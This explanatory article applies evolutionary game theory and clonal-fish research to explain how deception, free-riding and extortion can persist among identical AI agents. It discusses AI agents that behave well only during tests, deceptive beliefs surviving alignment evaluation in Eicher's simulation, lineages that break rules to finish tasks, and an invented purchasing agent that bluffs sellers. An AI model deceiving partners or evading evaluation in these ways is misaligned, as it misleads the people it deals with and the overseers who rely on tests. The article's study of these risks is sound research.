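# How deception, free-riding and extortion can persist among AI agents with identical designs

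## What identical AI agents share, and what selection acts on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message, running code or placing an order, and the surrounding software carries them out. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is cheap, so a company that has trained one can run it as many agents at once. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use. Copies of one agent share a *design*, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the program code and the surrounding software.

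An agent's *strategy* is how it chooses what to do in each situation of a game, which may involve chance. A *type* is all the agents in a population that follow the same strategy or carry the same instruction. *Selection* is any process that makes better-scoring types more common. In biology, this happens through reproduction. Among AI agents, it can happen when a user drops a disappointing assistant or a developer copies the configuration that earned the most.

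Even when every agent has the same code and the same surroundings, two or more types often last side by side, a condition that biologists call *polymorphism*. This is surprising because the strategy that scores best in those surroundings should apparently spread until every agent uses it. Some of the types that last profit by deceiving, free-riding or extorting.

How differences between copies arise and why selection does not remove them are separate questions. Random noise constantly makes copies differ, but selection may remove the difference by the next round. Conversely, a population that could sustain two types may contain only one because the other has never appeared.

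### How copies of one model come to differ

Chance is the most basic source of differences between identical agents. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 problems of a standard software-repair test. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then grew further apart because each step takes all the earlier ones as input.

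Bjarnason and colleagues found that some spread remained even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The chip rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Two identical agents that send the same request a minute apart may therefore get different answers because the number of requests from other users has changed.

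Instructions make larger and steadier differences. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put thirteen agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, for a week. A folder of text files defines each agent there, with separate files for things such as personality, operating rules and memory. Five of the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in the personality file. Their average message length ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261, for one told to explain. The default agent averaged 92. When the researchers kept the files constant and changed the model instead, the averages ranged only from 92 to 216. Message length is about the easiest behavior for an instruction to change, and one agent per condition is weak evidence, but the experiment shows that changing a text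 file can make two copies of a model differ more than changing the model does.

Memory can do the same without anyone writing different instructions. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 identical GPT-4o agents, which started with no memories, at random points on a grid. In the middle was a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. At every step, each agent moved, sent a message to its neighbours and wrote a short memory that it received back at the next step. The messages were of three kinds, depending on whether an agent was heading for the bar, waiting outside or already inside, and the same agent sent different kinds at different steps. The memories were more specific to each agent. One agent repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room, while most of the others pursued their own enjoyment.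 This is an anecdote about one agent, but the same group had already reported distinct behaviour among ten initially undifferentiated agents in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024).

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, estimated how much persona and memory matter by transplanting them between agents. They ran 50 agents on one model, each with its own persona (a fixed character description) and self-written memory. They then gave some agents another agent's persona or memory and repeated a set of personality tests. Either transplant moved the recipient's results about 60% of the way toward the donor's, and memory moved them slightly further than persona. When they restarted a running world with two agents' memories and conversations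 exchanged, the recipient behaved like its donor from the next turn. The 60% figure comes from twenty recipients but only one donor, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. A donor with a milder persona might well have a smaller effect.

Finally, identical agents can come to differ because they meet different partners, and so read different messages and build up different memories. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, coded nearly 14,000 messages from group discussions among language models and found that the differences in behaviour disappeared when the agents ran alone. But agents differed less from one another in groups running a single model than in groups running several. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that interacting models converge in meaning, and that removing their memory varied their wording but not their content. Conversation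 can therefore make copies more alike as well as more different, so a lasting split in behaviour needs a more specific cause.

### What can be passed on

Selection cannot act on most of these differences as they stand. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions can be met without reproduction, through imitation or any other process that passes information from one round to the next.

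Selection cannot act on shared weights because they do not vary. Sampled tokens do vary, but a lucky sample is lost when the run ends unless the agent writes the outcome into its memory or a developer saves the transcript. Prompts, saved memories and configuration files meet all three conditions for selection, because they differ between copies of an agent, software duplicates them exactly, and users keep the ones that work. Agents with identical weights can therefore still differ in ways that selection acts on.

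*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that rely on text files to carry information between sessions, because the underlying model retains nothing. Each time an agent wakes, the software gives the model files about who the agent is and how it should act, and the agent can revise those files for its successor. One agent rewrote its file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The six agents do not seem to run on a single model, so they are not a clean test of copies, but copies would pass on changes through files in the same way.

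Retraining is a slightly odd case. If a developer trains the next model on the transcripts of successful agents, the variation is in the transcripts, but the result reaches every copy at once. Hammond and colleagues compare training by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, to the growth of a single organism. In their comparison, evolution corresponds to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban.

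It also matters what one counts as the thing that spreads. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on AI personas that pass from user to user, argues that the replicator is the underlying meme and that the persona is more like a symptom. A reader's comment on the essay disputes that such entities evolve in a Darwinian way. If the essay is right about what replicates, a prompt that produces honesty in one setting and deceit in another spreads according to its average success across both. Counting honest and dishonest agents on a given day would then be a poor way to predict later behavior.

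Shared weights still matter, because the same kind of selection on inherited text can lead to different outcomes depending on the underlying model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which populations of agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations kept cooperation at around 80 to 90%. GPT-4 populations began near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%.

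### The arithmetic of selection

The standard example of a conflict between individual and common gain is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Yet two defectors earn only 1 each, less than the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating.

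To see what selection makes of this, take a large population in which agents meet at random. The *replicator equation*, which the online primer *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits to Taylor and Jonker (1978), gives the speed at which a type's share changes:

rate of change of share = share × (type's payoff − population's average payoff)

Suppose 90% of the agents always cooperate and 10% always defect. A cooperator earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average, and a defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population's average payoff is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. The defectors' share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.89) = 0.171, and the cooperators' share shrinks at the same rate. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every mixture, so they take over, and the average payoff falls to 1.

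Here, as one might naively expect, selection leaves only one strategy, the bad one of always defecting. This is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which means that once everyone uses it, selection cannot replace it with a rare alternative. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0, while the defectors earn about 1. The concept comes from a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

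The outcome changes if two defectors who meet lose 1 each instead of gaining 1, perhaps because they wreck the deal they were both trying to cheat on. (The game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.) With 90% cooperators, a defector earns 4.4 against a cooperator's 2.7, and defection spreads as before. With only 10% cooperators, a defector earns 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, a cooperator earns 0.3, and cooperation spreads. When a third of the agents cooperate, both types earn exactly 1 and neither share changes. If chance moves the mixture away from this point, selection moves it back.

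This is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it is, and it is negative because the rare type does better. The classic case is the sex ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* recounts Ronald Fisher's argument that the rarer sex has the higher fitness, so the ratio settles at equal numbers. The argument holds even when males and females live in the same surroundings. The puzzle about identical agents comes from assuming that given surroundings have one best strategy, and that assumption fails once the other agents are part of the surroundings.

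The balance need not be a good outcome. In the altered game everyone earns 1, including the defectors, whereas universal cooperation would give each agent 3. The same average rate of defection, two times in three, could come from specialists that each always take one action or from agents that all follow one *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions with fixed probabilities.

The equation also simplifies by assuming random meetings, exact copying and a population so large that luck averages out. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review its use for mixed populations of humans and machines. They point out that such models typically treat artificial agents as independent, while real ones may act together because one company owns them. This is a serious limitation for copies of a single model, because an update from the developer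 can change every agent overnight, regardless of payoffs.

### Deception, free-riding and extortion as payoffs

Deception, free-riding and extortion are each defined by their effect on payoffs, and none of them requires intent.

*Deception* is giving or withholding signals so that others act on false beliefs, to the deceiver's benefit. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, if a partner cooperates only when it expects cooperation, a false promise to cooperate changes the outcome from 1 each to 5 for the deceiver and 0 for the partner. This works only if partners believe promises, and they have reason to believe them only while most are true. Deception may therefore be subject to negative frequency dependence, meaning that it works less well as it becomes more common.

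*Free-riding* is taking a share of a common benefit while contributing little or nothing to it. Suppose four agents can each put 1 unit into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among them. If all contribute, each gains 1. If one holds back, it gains 1.5 and the other three gain 0.5 each. Holding back is better by 0.5 no matter how many others contribute. In this simple version, contributors gain no advantage from being rare, so the question is how any of them survive.

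*Extortion* requires a repeated game. An extorting strategy keeps its own surplus at a fixed multiple of its partner's, so that the partner earns most by cooperating. With the payoffs above, an agent's surplus is whatever it earns beyond the mutual-defection payoff of 1. If the multiple is three, a partner that raises its own payoff by 0.5 a round raises the extorter's by 1.5, and it can avoid this only by earning less itself.

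### How the concern entered AI safety

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, brought evolutionary arguments about AI to a wide audience. He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish agents, whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense. One of his examples applies well to copies of a single model. Some users will tell an agent not to break the law, while others will tell it not to get caught breaking the law. He expects agents given the second instruction to tend to outcompete the others because they have more options.

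He then argues that training objectives cannot select against all deception. An objective rewards the behaviour that someone measures. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits because their software changed how the engine ran during tests, so a government that meant to reward clean engines rewarded clean test results. Human societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, since many people cheat only when they are unlikely to be caught. An agent that can tell a test from real use could likewise behave well only during tests. Even if few agents can do this at first, people will be slower to switch those agents off, so the trait will become more common. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on the paper in its account of evolutionary pressures.

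If deceptive and honest agents score alike on a test, choosing agents by score cannot separate them. This doesn't show that deceptive agents will increase relative to honest ones, or how many there will be, and on those questions Hendrycks offers analogies rather than a model. Eicher (2026) provides a model in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a score on an alignment test. Deceptive beliefs score well but do harm. AI models with better test scores leave more descendants. When 10% of the pool came from a deceptive cluster, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive.

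Deceptive beliefs scored as well on average as benign ones, and both scored higher than a neutral group, so selection removed the neutral beliefs and left the other two. (The rise is probably smaller than the two figures suggest, because the final count includes any harmful belief with a positive score, even some from the neutral cluster.) When the test tracked true value perfectly, deceptive beliefs vanished. In the more complex runs, only a combination of improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation significantly reduced deception without lowering alignment scores. None of these results depends on rarity. Deception lasts in Eicher's model because the test cannot detect it, whereas in the altered game above it would last even if everyone knew who the defectors were, so a better test helps in Eicher's model but may do nothing in the altered game.

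Hammond and colleagues treat selection pressures as one of seven risk factors in multi-agent systems. They expect competition to favor traits such as deceptiveness and spite, especially where agents succeed by outscoring others, since one agent's loss is then another's gain. They also say that models may learn vengefulness and similar habits from human data, and that agents which keep exploiting each other's weaknesses can push each other to develop new capabilities. They list shared models as a cause of correlated failures, because agents running on the same model may all fail in the same way at the same time. That risk comes from copies behaving alike, but copies may also pose risks by behaving differently. Agents with the same security flaw, for example, may still differ in whether they keep their promises.

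They recommend evolutionary game theory for research, including frequency-dependent selection, and single out the *intensity of selection*, which is how quickly agents adopt the successful behaviour of their peers, or how quickly users and developers replace agents. They note that this can be measured, but a figure usually holds only for the population and setting it came from. They leave open which of the theory's concepts apply to artificial agents as they are and which need changing first.

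## One randomising design or a mix of specialists: the Hawk-Dove game

The altered Prisoner's Dilemma above, in which two defectors damage each other, has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game, the model of animal fights in Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper. Selection in this game preserves both an aggressive and a peaceful action. It does not determine whether every agent uses both or some always fight and others never do, a difference that matters in practice to anyone who runs a population of copies.

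### Why fighting settles at V/C

Two agents want the same thing, which is worth V. An agent that plays Hawk fights for it. An agent that plays Dove leaves it to a Hawk but splits it with another Dove. Two Hawks each get half the prize on average, but they also share the cost of the fight, C. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Partner plays Hawk | Partner plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
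| Agent plays Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Among AI agents, the prize could be a block of computing time that two agents have requested, and the loss from a fight could be the time wasted while neither gives way.

If a fight costs less than the prize is worth, Hawk is the better action against either opponent, and everyone ends up fighting. If it costs more, the better action depends on what the others do. Suppose agents play Hawk in a share h of all encounters. Then:

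Hawk's average payoff = h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

Dove's average payoff = (1 − h)V/2

Hawk's advantage = (V − hC)/2

The advantage is positive when h is below V/C and negative when h is above it. Under the replicator equation, Hawk therefore spreads when rare, declines when common, and settles at a share of V/C.

With V = 2 and C = 4, agents play Hawk half the time and earn 0.5 each on average, whereas a population of Doves would earn 1 each. Raising the cost of a fight to 20 cuts the Hawk share to 10% and lifts everyone's average payoff to 0.9, because the drop in the number of fights more than offsets the higher cost of each one. Raising the cost further would keep shrinking the Hawk share but never eliminate it.

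Simulated agents mostly behave as the formula predicts. The computer model in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* set the value of the prize at 6. When agents mixed freely, the share of Hawks settled at the predicted level for fight costs between 6.67 and 14. At a cost of 6.5, where the formula predicts 92% Hawks, the few remaining Doves disappeared by chance. The Hawks then lost more than they gained in the average fight, and the population died out.

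### Two populations with the same average

An agent with a mixed strategy plays Hawk with probability p, and its expected payoff is Dove's payoff plus p times Hawk's advantage over Dove. When the population as a whole plays Hawk at the rate V/C, that advantage is zero, so an agent does equally well whether it always plays Hawk, never does or randomises with any probability.

Very different populations can produce the same equilibrium mix of Hawk and Dove play. With V/C = 1/2, the agents could all toss coins, they could be half pure Hawks and half pure Doves, or they could be one third Hawks, one third Doves and one third coin-tossers. In each of these populations every type earns the average payoff, so selection under the replicator equation favours none of the populations over the others. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, contrasted a complex population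 of simple individuals with a simple population of complex ones, and noted that some theories treat the two as equivalent.

Fisher's argument about the sex ratio has the same ambiguity. *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* (Orzack and Hines, 2005) points out that the argument leaves open whether each parent has both sons and daughters or some parents have only sons and others only daughters.

For AI agents, counting how many fought on a given day would not distinguish a mix of specialists from identical randomisers either. An operator would have to follow individual agents over many encounters. The distinction matters when the operator tries to reduce the fighting. If it bans every agent that starts a fight, a population of specialists soon loses its Hawks, and the fighting stops until a new Hawk appears. Among identical randomisers, the same rule removes agents that are no more aggressive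 than the rest, and their replacements fight just as often, so the operator has to change the strategy that all the copies share.

### What chance does in a finite population

In a finite population, chance constantly pushes the share of Hawk play a little above or below V/C, and there is a good argument that these disturbances should favour randomisers. Suppose again that V = 2 and C = 4. If the share of Hawk play drifts up to 60%, Hawks earn 0.2, Doves 0.4 and randomisers 0.3, while the population's average is 0.28. If it drifts down to 40%, Hawks earn 0.8, Doves 0.6 and randomisers 0.7, while the average is 0.68. Randomisers are never the best type, but they beat the average in both cases. In general, they beat it by (C/2)(V/C − h)², where h is the share of Hawk play, and this is positive whenever h differs from V/C.

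In Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith's simulations of finite populations, randomisers won more often than not, but their chance of winning stayed well short of certainty however large the population was. This contradicted the trembling-hand hypothesis, the conclusion of many theorists that randomisers would eventually take over a finite population. Orzack and Hines found that a finite population has effects of similar size for and against a single randomising type. In their simulations, that type took over much less often than earlier work had reported.

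Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explain why in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*. In their model, the K agents in a population meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and the strategy with the higher payoff is slightly more likely to spread. With three types, the states in which the population fights at the rate V/C form a straight line. Selection quickly returns the population to this line whenever chance moves it off, but may return it to a slightly different point. The population therefore drifts along the line until it reaches an end, where one type has disappeared.

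The randomisers have a steady advantage, for the reason given above. This advantage is weaker in a larger population, because luck disturbs the balance less. But the random drift that might eliminate the randomisers weakens in the same proportion, so their chance of winning levels off below one as the population grows.

Nunn and colleagues work out this chance for C = 2V, where the randomisers toss a fair coin. If Doves start with a share d of the population and Hawks with the same share, then:

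chance that randomisers take over = 1 − g(d)/g(1/2), where g(d) = 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d)

With equal thirds of Hawks, Doves and randomisers, g(1/3) is 0.0446 and g(1/2) is 0.0902, so the randomisers take over with a probability of about 0.505. Otherwise they disappear and leave an even mix of pure Hawks and pure Doves. (The function g is the lower incomplete gamma function. Nunn and colleagues define it correctly but write it with the symbol that usually denotes the upper one, which would give an impossible probability of −0.05.)

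The figure of 0.505 seems slightly too low. Under the paper's replacement rule, chance variation keeps the share of Hawk play at a mean squared distance of 2/K from one half. At that distance, selection raises the randomisers' share r by r/(2K) per unit of time, while chance adds a variance of r(1 − r)/K. These rates give a takeover probability of 1 − (1 − r)², which is 5/9, or about 0.56, when r is a third. Nunn and colleagues report that simulations matched their formula, but they simulated the equations that approximate the population, not the individual agents. On either figure, randomisers that start from equal thirds have a takeover probability not much above one half.

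The odds are much more uneven when one side starts out rare. By the paper's formula, a single randomiser that appears among 1,000 specialists has about a 1.7 in 1,000 chance of taking over, compared with 1 in 1,000 by luck alone. One Hawk and one Dove that appear together among 1,000 randomisers have only about a 6 in a million chance of replacing them. If pure Hawks, pure Doves and randomisers are the only possible types, and new ones occasionally appear, Nunn and colleagues therefore expect randomisers to dominate large populations in the long run.

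That long run can be extremely long, depending on whether the two types lie on the same side of V/C. If both fight less often than V/C, or both more often, one disappears after a time proportional to K. If one fights more often and the other less, each does better when it is rare, and they coexist for a time that grows exponentially with K. Doubling the population roughly doubles the coexistence time in the first case and roughly squares it in the second.

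With three types, the first to die out is almost always one of the two on the same side of the balance point. Nunn and colleagues show a run of 2,000 agents that began with equal numbers of three types, which played Hawk 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. The balance point was 50%. Selection slightly favoured the 30% type over the 10% type, but the 30% type died out, and the 10% and 90% types coexisted.

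Nunn and colleagues also ask what happens when slightly altered types keep appearing. If every type fights less often than V/C, selection favours the ones closest to V/C, more strongly in larger populations, so they all end up very near it. If pure Hawks are already present on the other side, selection still favours types nearer to V/C, but the pull no longer grows with the size of the population. Luck can then carry the peaceful types a long way from V/C, and specialists develop without any advantage over randomisers. (In other games selection itself splits a uniform population, which is how contributors and free-riders can arise.)

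For AI agents, this suggests that the starting point often matters more than selection. If a developer ships one instruction to insist on half of all requests, every copy randomises, and specialists will hardly ever displace them. If users write their own instructions, and some tell their agents never to back down while others tell theirs to avoid disputes, the population begins as a mix of specialists. With thousands of agents, that mix would last longer than anyone would run the system, unless randomisers got in or the developer changed all the agents at once. These results may not apply to agents that remember who backed down last time, because they would be playing a different game.

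### When all copies share their luck

In the Hawk-Dove game, an agent's luck depends on whom it meets. But copies of one model may succeed or fail together, for example when a platform changes its rules and blocks everything that behaves in a certain way. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) studied selection under this kind of shared luck in animals and people. Several papers from November 2026 apply their model to AI.

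Each individual takes one of two actions. In every generation the environment rewards one of the actions, the same one for everybody. Individuals that took the rewarded action leave m copies, and the others leave none. Copies inherit their parent's strategy, and all the descendants of one ancestor form a lineage.

Suppose a bad act, such as breaking a rule to finish a task, pays off in a share p of generations, and good conduct pays off in the rest. A lineage takes the bad act with probability f. When the bad act pays off, the lineage grows by a factor of mf, because only the copies that took it reproduce. Otherwise it grows by m(1 − f). Over many generations these factors multiply, so the quantity to maximise is the average of their logarithms:

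growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The curve's slope is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is its maximum. The fastest-growing lineage therefore takes each action as often as that action succeeds.

If the bad act pays off a tenth of the time and m is 2, the growth rates work out as follows:

| Share of copies taking the bad act | Long-run growth per generation |
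|---|---|
| 0% | dies out |
| 1% | × 1.25 |
| 10% | × 1.44 |
| 20% | × 1.39 |
| 50% | × 1.00 |

A lineage that never misbehaves dies out the first time that only misbehaviour pays off. One that misbehaves 1% of the time survives, but after 100 generations it would typically be nearly two million times smaller than one that misbehaves 10% of the time. So selection keeps misbehaviour at 10%, but because all the copies follow the same mixed strategy, there is no bad type for an operator to pick out and remove.

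This is against the individual copy's interest. A copy that never misbehaves succeeds 90% of the time, while one that matches the environment succeeds 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example in which finishing the task works 80% of the time and following a rule of conduct works 20%. It compares the mixture to a diversified portfolio, which gives up some average return so that no single event can wipe it out.

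A Hawk does well when other Hawks are rare, but in this model an agent's success does not depend on what the others do, so the bad act persists for a different reason. In the Hawk-Dove game, specialists (pure Hawks and pure Doves) can also coexist almost indefinitely. Under shared luck, a lineage that always or never takes the bad act dies out in the first generation that rewards the opposite behaviour, so only randomisers are left.

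Among the randomisers, selection is weak near the best mixture. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that the loss in growth rises with the square of the distance from that mixture. A lineage that misbehaves 12% of the time instead of 10% grows only about 0.2% more slowly per generation. A range of rates around 10% should therefore persist for quite a while.

Shared luck can also preserve good behaviour that selection would otherwise remove. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers copies that can either spend some of their resources on helping people or use everything to replicate. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But copies that share weights and infrastructure may all fail at once, and people may then prefer to restore the ones that helped them. A lineage can then grow fastest with some copies of each kind,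 or with all of them helping if people reward helpers accurately enough. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell which copies helped, or once the AI systems can restore themselves.

The result that a lineage keeps taking a bad act in a tenth of cases depends on two strong assumptions. One is that all copies share the same luck. If each copy serves a different user and the users judge independently, a lineage always has some copies that succeed, and the fastest-growing lineage never takes an act that succeeds only a tenth of the time. If luck is partly shared, the rate falls in between. For an act that succeeds a fifth of the time, Brennan and colleagues calculate that a lineage should take it in 12% of cases if luck is shared in half of all generations, and in 3% of cases if luck is shared in a tenth.

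The other assumption is that copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. Suppose instead that copies that refuse the bad act when it would pay off keep a tenth of their usual number, while copies that commit it at the wrong time still leave no descendants. The best rate for the bad act then falls from a tenth to zero. This seems closer to ordinary use, since a company whose agent refuses a shady request will rarely delete every copy of it. Leniency towards violators raises the best rate. If copies that commit the bad act at the wrong time keep half their usual number, and copies that refuse it when it would pay off still leave no descendants, the best rate doubles from a tenth to a fifth.

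It also matters whether developers copy successful agents or train on their successes. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with rewards of this kind. A network that learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and kept training on its whole history, chose each action in close proportion to how often it was rewarded. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions, using a standard reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE, moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. Under that kind of training, a bad act that is rewarded a tenth of the time would tend to disappear, and one that is rewarded most of the time would tend to become universal. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on an open-weight language model but have not yet run it.

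## Clones raised alike: how small differences become lasting ones

In the Hawk-Dove game, a mix of specialists can last almost indefinitely once it exists. But copies of one agent start out alike, so something must first turn some of them into specialists. Biologists have studied the same problem in the Amazon molly, a small, all-female freshwater fish that clones itself. A mother needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but her young carry only her genes. Each brood is therefore genetically identical, and because the young need no parental care, researchers can separate them on the day of birth.

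### Identical fish with different habits

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) divided twelve newborn fish from each of eight broods among three groups. The first group lived alone from birth. The second spent 7 days with three sisters before living alone, and the third spent 28. All had the same kind of tank, temperature and food. At seven weeks, the researchers put each of the 94 surviving fish in an empty round arena and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They tested every fish four times, on alternate days.

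A fish that swam far in one test was more likely than its sisters to swim far in the next, even though they had the same genes and were raised alike. Biologists measure such consistency by *repeatability*, the share of variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Repeatability was 0.35 both in the fish isolated from birth and in those that had 7 days of company, and 0.29 in those that had 28 days. Roughly a third of the variation therefore came from differences between fish, and the rest from the same fish behaving differently from one test to the next.

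Bierbach and colleagues expected isolation to dampen individuality and company to strengthen it, but found neither effect. The estimates are rough, however, because each group had only about 31 fish. The 95% interval for the isolated fish runs from 0.13 to 0.52, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of company. The surroundings were also not perfectly identical, since neighbouring fish shared water and could smell one another.

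Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 clones every three seconds during daylight for their first 70 days to find out when the differences begin (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). The fish already differed in swimming speed on day one, when its repeatability from hour to hour was 0.65. The differences then widened, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth. Neither body size nor the mother's identity explained these differences. The early start suggests a cause before birth, or perhaps in the few hours before the fish reached their tanks, while the widening suggests that behaviour feeds back on itself.

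In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 clones of 13 mothers for four weeks. About half lived in water from a predatory fish's tank. The researchers fed the predator a small molly twice a week so that the water would smell of predation. These clones swam more slowly and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the clones in clean water did.

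This time, the mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and differences between fish with the same mother accounted for only 6%. For time spent near the refuge, the mother's identity accounted for 2% and differences between fish with the same mother for 27%. Some of the individuality in the earlier experiments, which had only seven and eight mothers, may therefore have been differences between families.

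Sisters resembled each other in speed, but a mother's own speed did not predict her daughters' speed, so selection for fast mothers would probably not make the next generation faster.

### Why the differences do not wash out

A hungry animal can be expected to take more risks than a well-fed one. *The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, by Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues, examines a harder case, in which individuals stand to gain and lose the same from each action but still behave differently. This is puzzling because a given problem would be expected to have one best solution. Even if several were equally good, an individual could switch freely between them, so it is also unclear why each should stick to one.

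The variety is the easier part to explain, because an individual may gain by doing what others do not. In a group of foraging animals, some ("producers") search for food and others ("scroungers") eat what the producers find. As scrounging spreads, more scroungers compete for fewer finds, so each gets less food. This kind of free-riding therefore does best when rare, which allows both behaviours to persist. But, as in the Hawk-Dove game, the advantage of being rare explains only the overall proportions, not why each animal sticks to one role.

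Consistency can come from feedback between an animal's behaviour and its condition, which includes its skills and experience. Suppose searching and scrounging each yield 2 units of food a day, and each day of practice adds 0.1 to the yield of the activity practised. A bird that happens to search on the first day then gets 2.1 by searching and 2 by scrounging, so it searches again. After ten days of searching, the difference is 1 unit a day, although the bird could equally well have become a scrounger if it had scrounged on the first day. Wolf and colleagues give the example of an animal that learns to recognise predators in a dangerous feeding place, which makes returning less risky for it than for an animal that has never been there. Strength can work the same way, since a strong animal wins more food and so stays strong.

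An animal may also gain from being predictable. Suppose that rivals in the Hawk-Dove game watch each other's fights, yield to an opponent that fought last time and fight one that yielded. Take a prize worth 2 and a fight that costs 4, as before. An animal known as a fighter meets opponents that yield, so it earns 2 by fighting again and only 1 by yielding. An animal known to yield meets opponents that fight, so it earns 0 by yielding again and −1 by fighting. Each does best in that meeting by repeating itself. Watching, in turn, is worthwhile only because the others are consistent. (A later case, in which agents can pay to check a partner's honesty, depends on a similar link.)

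This convention could break down if an animal known to yield accepted the loss of 1 in order to become known as a fighter and earn 2 next time. It is therefore stable only if animals do not plan ahead or if one fight is not enough to change a reputation. Wolf and colleagues cite a survey of several animal groups in which previous winners were almost twice as likely to win their next contest, even against a new opponent, while previous losers were more than five times less likely to win. They offer conventions of this kind as one possible explanation.

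Of these three mechanisms, only feedback could have acted during the lives of the mollies isolated from birth, because they had no rivals to watch them and no group in which their behaviour could be rare. Evolution may also have favoured mothers whose clones vary from birth, because varied offspring spread the risk when they all face the same unpredictable conditions. Bierbach and colleagues and Laskowski and colleagues raise this possibility, but neither group tested it in these experiments.

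### One unlucky bluff

Software agents that learn by trial and error can develop lasting differences too. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually report the best run or the average of many runs, which hides how far apart identical learners can end up. Learning is *path-dependent*, meaning that what a learner tries next depends on what has happened to it so far, so an early accident can affect everything that follows. In the standard example, the *hot stove effect*, someone who burns a hand on one stove may avoid all stoves and so never discover that most are cold.

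An invented example shows how this could make some clones honest and others dishonest. Two copies of a purchasing agent can either negotiate honestly, which always gains 1, or bluff about a rival offer. A bluff gains 3 if the seller believes it, which happens 80% of the time, and loses 3 otherwise, so it gains 1.8 on average. Each copy records the average result of each approach and uses whichever looks better. Both start with a bluff.

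The seller believes the first copy's bluff. That copy's average for bluffing is now 3, so it bluffs again. The second copy gets caught. Its average for bluffing is now −3, so it switches to honest negotiation, which earns 1 every time. Because it never bluffs again, it never corrects the −3. The copies now behave differently even though they have the same code and faced the same odds.

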